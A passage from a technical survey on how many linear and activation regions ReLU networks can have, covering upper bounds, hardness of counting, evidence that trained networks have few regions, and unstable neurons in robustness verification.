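over all whole numbers j1, …, jL from zero upwards that meet three limits. Each j may be no larger than the number of inputs, no larger than the width of its own layer, and no larger than w − j for any earlier layer. The products arise because every layer cuts each region left by the layers before it. The last limit reflects a loss of dimensions. If only three neurons of a layer are on in some region, that layer passes on at most three independent numbers, and later layers can cut the region only along those three dimensions. If all the neurons are off, later layers can't cut the region at all.

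The smallest example has two inputs and two layers of one neuron each. When the first neuron is off, the second receives a constant input and can't switch, so at most three of the four conceivable patterns can occur, which matches the formula. Two neurons in the same layer can produce all four.

The next table applies these results to 60 neurons and two inputs. Each layer of 20 neurons can cut an existing region into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 parts, so the upper bound for three such layers is 211³.

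| Network | Result | Number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| Any 60 neurons | Conceivable patterns, 2^60 | about 1.15 × 10^18 |
| Three layers of 20 | Upper bound of Serra and colleagues | 9,393,931 |
| Three layers of 20 | Construction of Serra and colleagues | 3,089,251 |
| Three layers of 20 | Construction of Montúfar and colleagues | 2,110,000 |
| One layer of 60 | Exact maximum | 1,831 |

With two inputs, depth can raise the maximum more than a thousandfold, but the result is still a tiny fraction of 2^60. Serra and colleagues prove that depth loses this advantage when there are at least as many inputs as neurons, since a single layer can then have more regions than several equal layers with the same total number of neurons. Image classifiers with few neurons meet this condition, because even a small MNIST image provides 784 inputs.

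Narrow layers near the input also lower the bound, because they limit the dimensions available to every later layer. If the inputs outnumber the neurons in each of two layers, moving a neuron from the first layer to the second always reduces the bound.

### Ways of counting

Serra and colleagues count the regions of a trained network exactly, using a mixed-integer encoding with an on/off switch for every neuron, similar to the one some verifiers use. The solver lists every combination of switch positions that some input produces, rather than looking for a counterexample. On a border between regions, a neuron's pre-activation is exactly zero and its switch could be in either position, so the method accepts a combination only if every neuron marked as on has an output above zero.

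They applied it to MNIST classifiers with 22 neurons in two hidden layers, training ten networks for each way of dividing the neurons between the layers. They counted all the regions in the full input space, where each of the 784 pixels lies between 0 and 1. The number of regions changed with the widths of the layers much as the upper bound did. Among networks without a very narrow layer, they also found early evidence that the number of regions is related to accuracy. However, networks of this size have only 2^22, or about 4.2 million, conceivable patterns.

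Another way to list regions is to start in one and cross each of its sides into a neighbour, then repeat this from each new region until no more appear. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) studies how regions connect in this way and how the connections relate to the training data. Stargalla and colleagues cite more than a dozen papers with algorithms for listing or exactly counting regions, including recent ones for networks with skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers. Any method that lists regions individually needs at least one step per region. A layer of 60 neurons with 784 inputs can have 2^60 regions, which is too many to list even with a fast algorithm.

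*Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) estimates the number of activation patterns without listing them all. Its program, MIPBound, adds random parity constraints to the mixed-integer encoding. Each constraint requires, for example, that an even number of neurons in a randomly chosen group be on. Each constraint removes about half of the remaining patterns, so a set of 1,024 patterns should shrink to about one after ten constraints.

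The program adds constraints until no pattern is left, then starts again with new ones. If patterns usually remain after many constraints, there were probably many at the start. For example, if at least one pattern remains after 11 constraints in each of 20 runs, Serra and Ramalingam's formula gives about 98% confidence that the network has more than 2^10 patterns. They report that the method is considerably faster than exact counting and gives numbers of a similar order of magnitude. The result is a lower bound, and checking whether any pattern remains can still take exponential time.

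Hanin and Rolnick count only the regions that meet a line or a plane through the input space. For a plane, their program adds the neurons one at a time, starting with the first layer, and keeps a list of polygons with the linear function that the network built so far computes on each. A new neuron's pre-activation is linear on each polygon, so the neuron's boundary crosses the polygon only if the pre-activation has different signs at two corners. In that case, the program cuts the polygon in two along the boundary. The same method works in three or more dimensions but soon becomes slow, because the number of regions grows quickly with the dimension.

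### How hard is counting?

Counting regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, and Stargalla and colleagues show that even estimating the number of linear regions is hard in deeper networks. They start from a logical formula with n true-or-false variables and build a network with n inputs and three hidden layers. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the network's output is zero everywhere, so it has one linear region. If some assignment does, it has at least 2^n + 1. An estimate accurate enough to distinguish these cases would therefore determine whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

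A reliable estimate would reveal whether the formula can be satisfied, which is NP-hard to decide. For networks with any number n of inputs, it is therefore NP-hard to guarantee even an estimate that is never too high and at most 2^n times too low. The proof lets n grow with the formula, so the result does not cover networks with a fixed, small number of inputs. For two hidden layers, the proof shows hardness only for somewhat smaller errors. The proof for three layers also shows that a small number of regions can be hard to count, since a formula with few solutions gives a network with relatively few regions.

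These results on estimation don't apply to activation regions. In the networks used for the proof, many activation regions can share one linear function, and it is hard to discover whether any other function occurs. It remains open whether the number of activation regions can be estimated efficiently, even for one hidden layer. In that case, the problem is the same as estimating how many pieces a set of hyperplanes cuts space into, and Stargalla and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm for this with a useful guarantee.

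Time is a bigger obstacle than memory. A program can go through all 2^N patterns, use linear programs to check whether each one is produced by any input, and store only the running total. But at a million patterns per second, checking a network with 60 neurons would take more than 36,000 years. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that trained networks might allow faster algorithms, because there is evidence that they have fewer regions than the worst case. Much of that evidence comes from Hanin and Rolnick.

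### The average number in a random network

Montúfar and colleagues asked how many regions the best possible weights could give. Hanin and Rolnick instead prove an upper bound on the average number when the weights and biases are random. Their theorem covers feed-forward ReLU networks with one output and no tied weights, which means that each connection has its own weight. It makes four assumptions:

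1. The weights have a joint probability density, so no exact set of values has a positive probability.
2. The biases of any group of neurons also have a density, even when all the weights and all the other biases are known.
3. Gradients stay moderate. There is a constant C_grad such that, for every neuron's pre-activation z, every input x and every whole number m ≥ 1, the average of ‖∇z(x)‖^m is at most C_grad^m.
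4. Biases are not too concentrated. There is a constant C_bias such that, for any k neurons, the joint density of their biases given all the other weights and biases is never above C_bias^k.

Under these assumptions, there are constants T and δ0, which depend only on C_grad and C_bias, such that the following holds for every cube with sides longer than δ0. If the network has N neurons and n inputs, the average number of activation regions that meet the cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

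(T·N)^n / n! if N ≥ n, and 2^N if N ≤ n.

Here T is a number, not the tent map. With 60 neurons and two inputs, the bound is 1,800·T² regions per unit of area. The formula doesn't include the number of layers, so for fixed n and T, doubling N multiplies the bound by 2^n however the neurons are arranged.

Depth can still affect the bound through its constants. In fully connected networks with standard random weights and layers of equal width, C_grad depends on the ratio of depth to width, so it can be large in a deep, narrow network. A large C_grad also explains why the tent map is consistent with the theorem. The map's slope doubles with every layer, and the pre-activations in the tenth layer have slopes of 512 or −512. Random weights concentrated closely around the tent map's values would therefore require a C_grad of about 512 or more, which makes the bound much weaker.

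Hanin and Rolnick also argue informally that the total over the entire input space should be about N^n/n!, the same as for one layer with many more neurons than inputs. They reason that, in wide random networks, a neuron adds about as many regions in a late layer as in an early one. The theorem covers only the number of regions per unit of volume. Multiplying every bias by the same positive number enlarges or shrinks all the regions by the same factor, so it changes their density but not their number.

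Because the theorem allows the weights to depend on each other, it also covers trained networks that meet the four assumptions. But it does not guarantee that C_grad and C_bias stay small during training, so Hanin and Rolnick tested this experimentally.

### What happens during training

They trained fully connected networks of various shapes on MNIST and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two random training images. They averaged each result over ten training runs, with five planes per run. Before training, the number of regions was close to N²/2. It fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and changed little overall across 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Networks with the same number of neurons had similar counts even when their depths differed.

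One of these networks had three layers of 20 neurons, for which N²/2 is 1,800. This number should be compared with the maximum for two inputs, because a network restricted to a plane is a network with two inputs. That maximum lies between 3,089,251 and 9,393,931, so the observed number is roughly 1,700 to 5,200 times smaller. Comparing it with 2^60 instead would give a ratio of about 6 × 10^14, but no choice of weights could produce 2^60 regions in a plane. The observed number is about the same as the 1,831 regions that one layer of 60 neurons would have, so the trained network had almost none of the extra regions that depth makes possible.

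At the start of training, most of the regions counted on these planes are probably crowded around the origin, far from the images, because the networks' initial biases were very small, with a standard deviation of 0.001. If all the biases were zero, multiplying an input by a positive number would leave every neuron's state unchanged, so each region would be a cone with its tip at the origin. With tiny biases, this is nearly true except close to the origin, so bounded regions should lie there. Of the 1,831 pieces made by 60 lines in general position, 1,711 are bounded and 120 extend to infinity. Hanin and Rolnick note that the area containing bounded regions grows as training increases the biases.

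Recognising digits is an easy task, and a harder one might force a network to use more regions. They tested this by replacing some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which the network could learn only by memorising them. The network had three layers of 32 neurons, and they counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. Along such a line, the maximum for this network is 33³ = 35,937 regions, and the expected number was about 96, one for each neuron. More random labels led to slightly more regions, but the number never changed by more than a small factor.

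In another test, a network of the same shape had to memorise random yes-or-no labels for random points in a plane. The network has only two inputs, so the count covers its whole input space, not just a slice. The expected number of regions was 96²/2 = 4,608, and the maximum is between about 44 million and 148 million. The number of regions rose as the network memorised more, but it stayed within a small factor of 4,608. Training failed when there was too much to memorise.

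Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights made little difference to the result. In these tests the network had to memorise 5,000 points. It started with about 4,608 regions, nearly one per point, so the task may not have required many more. The experiments show that ordinary training didn't create millions of regions where extra regions would have helped. They don't rule out that it could do so on a task that needed them. The networks in the tests described here were also small, with at most a few hundred neurons.

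### Where the bound and the slices stop being informative

The bound is useful when a network has few inputs and many neurons. When the inputs outnumber the N neurons, the bound is 2^N per unit of volume, so in a cube of volume one or more it rules out none of the 2^N possible patterns. The 60-neuron and 96-neuron MNIST networks have 784 inputs, so the theorem gives only this trivial bound for their full input space.

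The theorem's bound is also of little use when a network has only slightly more neurons than inputs. The CIFAR-10 network from the earlier comparisons has 3,172 ReLUs and 3,072 inputs. Even with T = 1, N^n/n! is about 10^1,375 for a network of this size, far more than the roughly 10^955 possible combinations of on and off.

A network can have few activation patterns on a slice of its input space and still have many in total. For example, a layer of 60 neurons with 784 inputs and random weights has 60 hyperplanes in general position, so all 2^60 patterns occur somewhere in the input space, but a typical plane through that space meets only 1,831 of them. The experiments compare trained networks with the maximum for a line or a plane, so they don't measure what fraction of all 2^N patterns a network can produce.

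The condition on the size of the cube is also necessary. Even the smallest cube meets at least one region, so a bound proportional to volume must fail for small enough cubes. In two dimensions, for example, a square with sides of 0.01 has an area of 0.0001, so a single region amounts to 10,000 per unit of area. The input region in a robustness proof is often a very small box with one dimension for every pixel, so neither the theorem nor the two-dimensional slices directly limit the number of patterns inside it.

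The theorem also concerns an average, and individual networks may have more regions. With one layer and hyperplanes in general position, the number of regions is always the same. In deeper networks it varies, and Hanin and Rolnick suspect that depth affects this variation more than the average. The theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks because they reuse weights at different positions in the image. Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result to hold for them but haven't checked the details.

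## Why do trained networks have so few patterns?

A network with three layers of 20 neurons can have more than three million regions on a plane, but Hanin and Rolnick found only about 1,800 in trained ones. One possible reason is that a neuron in a random network rarely switches more than a few times, and training doesn't much change that. Training might also push boundaries away from the data, or leave some neurons dead or redundant. These explanations are compatible, but some explain a low count on any line or plane through the input space, and others only near the training data.

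### Why neurons rarely switch many times

Consider a network with a single input x, restricted to an interval from a to b. For any neuron, let s(x) be the weighted sum it receives before adding the bias. The neuron switches wherever s(x) crosses a threshold t, which is minus the bias. Every boundary between two activation regions is a crossing of this kind, so

number of regions ≤ 1 + (total number of crossings, over all neurons).

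If all the weights and all the other biases are fixed, the graph of s is fixed too, and only the height of the threshold is random. Let n(t) be the number of times the graph crosses height t, and let ρ(t) be the probability density of the threshold. The average number of crossings is the integral of n(t)·ρ(t) over all t. If the density is never above C_bias, the average is at most C_bias times the integral of n(t).

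That last integral equals the total vertical distance the graph travels, with rises and falls both counted as positive. For example, a graph that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back crosses every height in between twice, so the integral is 2, and the graph has also travelled a distance of 2. The distance is the integral of |s′(x)| over the interval. If |s′(x)| is at most C_grad on average over the random weights, the distance is at most C_grad·(b − a) on average. Adding up all N neurons gives

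expected number of boundaries ≤ N·(b − a)·C_grad·C_bias.

The bound is 60 boundaries for 60 neurons on an interval of length 2, with slopes of about 1 and thresholds spread evenly between −1 and 1 (a density of 0.5). Depth raises the bound only if it makes the slopes steeper.

In an earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick give an exact version for any number of inputs. At each input, a neuron contributes the length of its gradient times the density of its bias at the value that would make it switch there, but only if a path of "on" neurons leads from it to the output. Adding up these contributions over all the neurons and a part of the input space gives the expected size of the boundaries between linear regions there. This size is the number of boundaries when the network has one input and their total length when it has two. According to the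 survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), other researchers have since obtained similar results for maxout networks, whose neurons output the largest of several weighted sums.

A network can therefore have very many regions in only two ways, and the tent map from the previous section illustrates both. By its tenth layer, the graph that reaches the neurons zigzags between 0 and 1 with slopes of 512 and −512, and these steep slopes make it cross the 1/2 threshold 512 times.

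Dividing that graph by 512 reduces the slopes to 1 and −1, but it also compresses the zigzag to heights between 0 and 1/512. A threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1 has a one in 512 chance of landing in that range. The neuron switches 512 times if it does and never otherwise, so it switches once on average. With moderate slopes, a neuron can switch many times only if its bias places the threshold within the zigzag's narrow range. Hanin and Rolnick argue that neither steep slopes nor such a precisely matched bias is likely in a properly initialised network, and that both seem hard to learn by gradient descent.

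### What happens when the tent map is perturbed

If networks with many regions need such precise weights, random changes to the weights should destroy their regions. Hanin and Rolnick tested this on a zigzag function with 2^n teeth, which a network can compute with 3n + 4 neurons. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to all the weights and biases. The perturbed function had far fewer pieces, though they show this only in a picture and don't give a count.

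Some changes do less damage. Suppose we reduce the output of every layer of the ten-layer tent map by 10%, so that its weights of 2 and −4 become 1.8 and −3.6. Following the turning points through the layers shows that 628 of the 1,024 pieces survive, whereas halving the outputs, as in the previous section, leaves only two. The number of pieces keeps growing as long as most of the zigzag still crosses the next layer's threshold. The picture is good evidence that unrelated errors in many weights can ruin the structure, but not every small change ruins a network with many regions.

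Hanin and Rolnick counted regions along lines through MNIST images and found that the number dipped slightly and then recovered during training, as it did on the planes in the previous section. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so it could have created more regions by making slopes steeper or lining up biases with a zigzag.

They also measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest boundary. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of neurons. With 100 neurons, that is about 0.004 to 0.015 in the units of the input. A network can thus have few regions on a line or a plane and still have a boundary very close to a typical point, since each neuron has a chance of switching nearby.

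### Does training change many on/off states?

If training barely changes the on/off states, a trained network inherits its small number of regions from the random network it started as. Theory supports this for very wide networks. In what researchers call lazy training, the network has so many weights that each one needs to change very little. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that in networks with one hidden layer, if all the parameters together move by a distance of at most ε, a measure of how densely boundaries lie near the data changes by at most a constant times ε. For very wide, deep networks, Hanin and Rolnick believe that C_grad stays bounded throughout training, but they haven't checked all the details.

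Many networks don't train lazily, and their boundaries move a long way, but their patterns might still settle early. Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Regime Change Hypothesis* on 18 combinations of network and dataset. After each training batch, they recorded the average size of the weight changes and the share of neurons that had flipped between on and off on a fixed set of validation inputs. They smoothed and rescaled both curves, then divided the average height of the weight curve by that of the flip curve. A ratio above 1 means that flips declined sooner, relative to their peak, than weight changes did.

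The ratio averaged 3.85, ranging from 1.7 to 12 for seven transformers, from 1.1 to 3.6 for seven convolutional networks, and from 0.71 to 1.23 for four fully connected networks. The lowest value came from a fully connected network trained on MNIST, where flips settled later than weights. The region counts described above also come from fully connected networks trained on MNIST, so the study provides little support for early settling in the setting where the scarcity of patterns is best documented.

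The high ratios for transformers may also reflect the training method. Pérez-Corral and colleagues didn't lower the learning rate over time, and they trained the transformers with AdamW, which rescales each update. The weights can then keep moving by similar amounts at every step, even if they only move back and forth. For GPT-2, the average height of the weight curve was 0.97 out of a maximum of about 1, so its updates hardly shrank. The flip curve fell to a low level early, but the curve is rescaled, so it doesn't show how many neurons flipped in total.

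The study also includes a proof that, for almost every network and input, a small enough change in the weights leaves the input's pattern unchanged. This follows from continuity, because pre-activations are almost never exactly zero and so can change slightly without changing sign. The proof doesn't establish how small the change must be, and it applies equally to trained and untrained networks, so it doesn't predict that patterns will settle. Even if they do settle, there could still be many of them, since a network that started with a million regions could settle early and keep them all.

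### Boundaries near the data

Several studies suggest that long training leaves fewer boundaries near the data. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) measured this by placing a small frame around each data point. The frame has 50 corners, found by stepping 0.005 both ways from the point along each of 25 random directions at right angles to each other. They passed the corners through the network and counted the neurons that were on at some corners and off at others. They call this count local complexity.

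The method counts the neurons whose boundaries cross the frame, not the regions they create. Ten boundaries can divide the frame into as few as 11 pieces, if they are parallel, or as many as 1,024. The method is also approximate in deeper layers, because it follows only the frame's corners, while earlier layers bend the space between them. Humayun and colleagues found that this distortion was small in a convolutional network for steps of up to about 0.014, but grew almost exponentially with depth for larger steps.

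In most of their experiments, local complexity fell after initialisation, rose until the network fitted its training data, and fell again much later. In a network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the second fall began after about 10,000 training steps. At about the same time, the network started to resist adversarial attacks. The second fall also occurred in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and in a small transformer trained on Shakespeare's text.

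The first two phases agree with the dip and recovery in Hanin and Rolnick's counts. Their experiments may have ended too early to show the third phase, since twenty epochs on 60,000 images in batches of 128 is about 9,400 steps. The comparison is loose, though, because the late fall comes sooner with more training data, and because lines and planes through the origin mostly pass far from any image.

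The boundaries that move away from the data don't necessarily disappear. Humayun and colleagues drew all the boundaries on a plane through three training images and found that, late in training, many had gathered around the decision boundary, where the network changes its answer. Local complexity can therefore fall while the total number of regions stays the same. This explanation accounts for the scarcity of patterns around the data, but the counts on whole planes need another explanation.

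Some networks with batch normalisation are exceptions. This technique rescales the values in each layer using their average and spread over a batch, and it tends to place boundaries close to the training data. In a CIFAR-10 network that used it, local complexity skipped the first fall, reached higher values and had a weaker late fall. In an 18-layer network with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising. Humayun and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their main experiments, so their results may not describe the many image classifiers that use it. They also have no theory of why the late fall happens or why it comes so late.

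### Weight decay and low-rank features

Patel and Montúfar define local complexity differently, in a way that allows proofs. They add a little random noise to every bias, work out the expected density of boundaries at each input, and average this over the data. The result is close to

sum over neurons of the average of ‖∇z(x)‖ · exp(−z(x)²/(2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)),

where z is the pre-activation and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The average is over the data and the noise, and a neuron counts only where it can affect the output. This is the crossing formula again, applied around the data instead of to a whole part of the input space.

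With σ = 0.1 and a gradient of length 1, a neuron contributes about 4 to local complexity at an input where its pre-activation is 0, but only 0.04 where its pre-activation is 0.3. Training can therefore lower local complexity by making gradients smaller or by moving pre-activations away from zero.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, should make gradients smaller, because gradients are products of weights. Patel and Montúfar derive a bound on local complexity that grows with log(1/λ), where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 halves this logarithm. They call the result informal, and its derivation borrows an assumption about the size of the weights from work on smooth networks. Across training runs with different values of λ, a linear fit based on the bound explained about 70% of the variation in final local complexity.

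Weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Humayun and colleagues used none in most of their experiments outside MNIST, and local complexity still fell late in training. The logarithmic bound is infinite when λ = 0, so it predicts nothing about these runs. When they varied λ on CIFAR-10, some values made the late fall happen earlier and others made it happen later.

The noisy measure can also fall without any boundary moving. For example, the neuron ReLU(wx) switches at x = 0 for every positive w, and its contribution to the measure there is w/(σ√(2π)). Halving w and doubling the neuron's output weight leaves the network's function unchanged but halves this contribution, because the noise now moves the boundary twice as far and the measure spreads it over a wider interval. Weight decay shrinks weights, so part of its effect on the measure could come from this. Counting neurons that change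 sign, as Humayun and colleagues do, avoids the problem because halving a pre-activation doesn't change its sign.

Low-rank features offer another route to fewer boundaries near the data. Suppose we move an input slightly in every possible direction and watch the pre-activations of one layer. If they respond in only three independent ways, the layer has a local rank of 3 there, and all its neurons depend on the same three combinations of inputs. With LR_l as the average local rank of layer l and n inputs, Patel and Montúfar prove that

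local complexity ≤ n·C_bias·C_grad·(√LR_1 + … + √LR_L).

Reducing every rank from 100 to 1 would lower this upper bound by a factor of 10, as long as the gradients didn't grow. To see whether local rank and local complexity fall together, they trained a network with four layers of 200 neurons to predict two outputs from 100 random inputs. They repeated this six times, and the correlation between the two over training was 0.85 in the second layer, 0.96 in the third and 0.99 in the fourth.

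Despite these high correlations, the low rank may not have caused the drop. Both quantities fell sharply late in training, so a third factor could have lowered them together. On MNIST, local rank changed in a more complicated way, although it did fall around the time of the second drop in local complexity. Patel and Montúfar leave open how training lowers local complexity.

### Dead and redundant neurons

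A dead neuron is off for every input, so it creates no boundaries between patterns. If d of a network's N neurons are dead, the network can have at most 2^(N−d) patterns. Dead neurons tend to stay dead because their weights receive no gradient.

In very narrow networks, every neuron in a layer can be off for all inputs, which makes the network's output constant. In *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023) trained networks with one input and five layers of four neurons each. About half of those that started from standard random weights collapsed in this way.

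A layer that is entirely off cuts earlier neurons off from the output, but this is extremely unlikely in wide networks. At a given input to a freshly initialised network, the chance that at least one layer is entirely off is at most the sum of 2^(−width) over the layers. This bound is 5/16, or about 31%, for five layers of four neurons, and about 2.5 × 10^−60 for four layers of 200. Patel and Montúfar also measured the number of cut-off neurons during training on MNIST and found none at any point in the wider of two networks. Individual neurons could still have been dead, because a single dead neuron doesn't block the others in its layer.

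Redundant neurons also reduce the number of patterns. If two neurons always switch together, they produce two patterns instead of four. Milkert and colleagues cite work by Frankle and Carbin in which removing about 95% of a network's weights did not reduce its accuracy much. This is evidence of redundant weights, but not necessarily of redundant neurons, because a neuron with 784 incoming weights would still have about 39 after losing 95% of them, enough to create its own boundary.

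More direct evidence comes from a network that Patel and Montúfar trained for a million steps on 1,000 MNIST images. It had one hidden layer of 5,000 neurons. A two-dimensional map of the neurons' weight vectors shows clusters late in training that were not there after 494 steps. Neurons with similar weights have nearly parallel boundaries, so together they produce few combinations of on and off. The map doesn't show how many neurons had become redundant.

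The region counts suggest that neither dead nor redundant neurons had a large effect in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments. The trained networks with 60 neurons kept about as many regions on a plane as 60 separate lines make. If half the neurons in a single layer of 60 were dead or exact copies of the other half, only 30 lines would remain, making 466 regions. Dead and redundant neurons could still matter in much narrower networks, or after far longer training.

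### Networks built to have many regions

If trained networks have few regions mainly because they start with few, a different start might give them more. Milkert and colleagues tried this with a modified tent map, in which the peak of each layer's triangle can be at any point a between 0 and 1:

x/a for x up to a, and (1 − x)/(1 − a) after that.

The d layers still make 2^d pieces wherever the peaks are. Two neurons per layer compute the triangle, a third adds up the zigzags from all the layers, and a fourth carries the bias. When every peak is at 1/2, the network can approximate x² efficiently by starting with x and subtracting a quarter of the first zigzag, a sixteenth of the second, and so on. With five zigzags, the approximation has 32 pieces and a largest error of 1/4,096 between 0 and 1.

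Training has two stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the positions of the peaks, which keeps all 2^d regions. In the second, it adjusts the weights directly, as in ordinary training, and can lose regions. The first stage is useful because gradient descent alone can't optimize for more regions. If a neuron's pre-activation is positive for every input, a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it positive, so the number of regions stays the same and the gradient of that number is zero.

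They compared this method with ordinary training on four smooth curves, using 500 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The networks had five hidden layers of four neurons each. The table shows the lowest mean squared error among 30 networks of each kind.

| Curve | Random start | 32 regions at the start, ordinary training | 32 regions at the start, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 2.1 × 10^−5 | 7.6 × 10^−7 | 7.9 × 10^−8 |
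| x^11 | 2.2 × 10^−5 | 1.9 × 10^−5 | 8.9 × 10^−7 |
| Sine | 4.5 × 10^−5 | 2.0 × 10^−7 | 5.1 × 10^−8 |
| tanh(3x) | 5.8 × 10^−5 | 1.1 × 10^−6 | 6.8 × 10^−8 |

The two-stage method reduced the error by a factor of about 25 to 890. Comparing the best networks is fairer than comparing averages, because about half of the randomly initialised networks collapsed. The extra regions also helped with unseen points. When trained on ten points of each curve, the two-stage networks had errors 3 to 43 times smaller at ten points between them, even though they started with more regions than training points.

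Some of this advantage probably comes from the shape of the networks rather than the number of regions. The construction suits curves that bend in one direction, as all four test curves do, and its rule for sizing each zigzag favours smooth curves. When Milkert and colleagues dropped this rule but kept the regions during the first stage, the best networks' errors were two to four times higher on three curves and slightly lower on the sine. The rule explains only a small part of the improvement in the best networks, but the experiments can't separate the effect of the number of regions from that of the convenient triangular shape.

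The results show that gradient descent can train networks with exponentially many regions. Hanin and Rolnick had suggested that using the full expressive power of deep networks might not be possible in practice, "at least with current methods". The qualification matters because changing the starting weights and what gradient descent adjusts was enough to train such networks, at least with one input. The experiments on MNIST and on random labels show only that ordinary training from random weights doesn't find networks of this kind.

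A task may also not need so many regions. Milkert and colleagues replaced the final, fully connected layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, with versions of their construction and retrained on ImageNet, starting the earlier layers from their pretrained weights. The new network did better early in training, but both versions ended with similar accuracy, slightly above the original 73.3%. The second stage of training, which had been critical for the curves, made no apparent difference here. They suggest that classification may not require a very precise decision boundary, and that a large regression task might benefit more. They report no region counts for either version of VGG-16, so the experiment does not show how many regions the classifier used.

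## How many neurons stay undecided in the region a verifier checks?

The counts in the last two sections come from lines and planes through the input space, or from small frames around data points. A verifier usually works in a small box around one image. Most neurons may never switch inside that box, and only those that stay unstable there can need a split.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake tested how much it helps to compute the limits l and u only for the box. They verified a digit classifier with 4,804 neurons, letting each pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. With limits computed for the box around each image, the solver examined an average of 1.9 subproblems and took 0.08 seconds. When they instead computed the limits for all possible images and imposed the box only afterwards, the limits were still valid,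 but the averages rose to 650 subproblems and 56 seconds.

### Why the number grows with the radius and the depth

Suppose a first-layer neuron has weights w and pre-activation z(a) at the original image a. If every pixel can change by up to ε, the pre-activation ranges exactly from

z(a) − ε·‖w‖₁ to z(a) + ε·‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The neuron is unstable when |z(a)| is smaller than ε·‖w‖₁. With 784 weights of size 0.05, the sum is 39.2. A radius of 0.01 then moves the pre-activation by at most 0.39, and a radius of 0.1 moves it by up to 3.9, so far more neurons can cross zero.

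In later layers, interval arithmetic finds the width of a neuron's input range by adding up the widths of the previous layer's output ranges, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Neurons that are always off add nothing, but the others can make the ranges wider with every layer. Part of this growth is real, because small changes to an image can grow as they pass through the network. The rest is error, because interval arithmetic treats neurons in the same layer as if they varied independently, even though they depend on the same pixels.

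Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, counted the unstable neurons in each layer of a digit classifier with the same architecture, at a radius of 0.1. Using linear programs to compute the limits, they found an average of 61 unstable neurons out of 3,136 in the first layer (about 2%), 185 out of 1,568 in the second (about 12%) and 32 out of 100 in the third (32%). These shares would have been higher if the researchers hadn't already removed the ReLUs of neurons that rarely switched.

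Interval arithmetic gave the same count in the first layer, where it is exact, and nearly the same in the second. In the third layer it left 70 neurons unstable instead of 32. An improved version reduced this to 43 by cancelling terms that pass through neurons known to be on. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, the neurons ReLU(2 + x) and ReLU(2 − x) are always on and sum to 4, but plain interval arithmetic only bounds the sum between 3 and 5.

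### Neurons that only appear to switch

The linear programs proved that, on average, at least 38 of the 70 third-layer neurons that plain intervals left unstable never change sign. Xiao and colleagues call the remaining 32 the exact number of unstable neurons, but their linear programs used relaxations, so some of these may never change sign either. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation were the earlier expression 0.4 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), it would never fall below 0.4, but the triangle relaxation would give a lower bound of −0.1, so the neuron would still be counted as unstable.

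Finding two inputs in the region that give a neuron's pre-activation opposite signs proves that the neuron switches. Proving that it never switches can be much harder. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes an exact method that finds the pre-activation's limits by solving mixed-integer programs, but for a neuron in a deep layer this can take exponential time, like verification itself. Researchers therefore usually report the number of unstable neurons, those whose computed bounds allow either sign. This number is an upper limit on the number that switch.

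Tjeng and colleagues first computed limits on neurons' inputs with intervals, then ran linear programs only for neurons whose sign was still uncertain. This cut the average time spent on limits from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds per image without increasing the number of subproblems. A neuron whose sign is uncertain over the whole region may also have a fixed sign in part of it. The verifier of Duong and colleagues uses this to avoid some splits during the search.

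### Measured shares

The next table gives averages for several networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified. The certified training in the table uses either a linear or a semidefinite relaxation to compute the bounds in its loss. The times include computing the limits.

| Network and training | ε | Neurons | Unstable | Time per image | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified (linear) | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 (2.5%) | 3.5 s | 1.89% |
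| MNIST, small convolutional, certified (linear) | 0.4 | 4,804 | 173 (3.6%) | 5.1 s | 26.13% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 (11.4%) | 136 s | 0.96% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified (linear) | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 (0.6%) | 46 s | 1.19% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 400 | 55 (13.8%) | 3.7 s | 4.02% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified (semidefinite) | 0.1 | 500 | 298 (59.5%) | 312 s | 4.18% |
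| CIFAR-10, residual, certified (linear) | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 (1.8%) | 15 s | 72.93% |

The total number of neurons predicts verification time poorly. The residual network has 215 times as many neurons as the network with one hidden layer, but its images took about a twentieth of the time to verify. The number of unstable neurons is a better predictor, but not always a reliable one. The large convolutional network and the network with one hidden layer both had about 300 unstable neurons, but the network with one hidden layer took nearly seven times as long. The initial bounds ruled out about seven of the ten labels for the convolutional network and none for the other, so the convolutional network had fewer score differences left to check.

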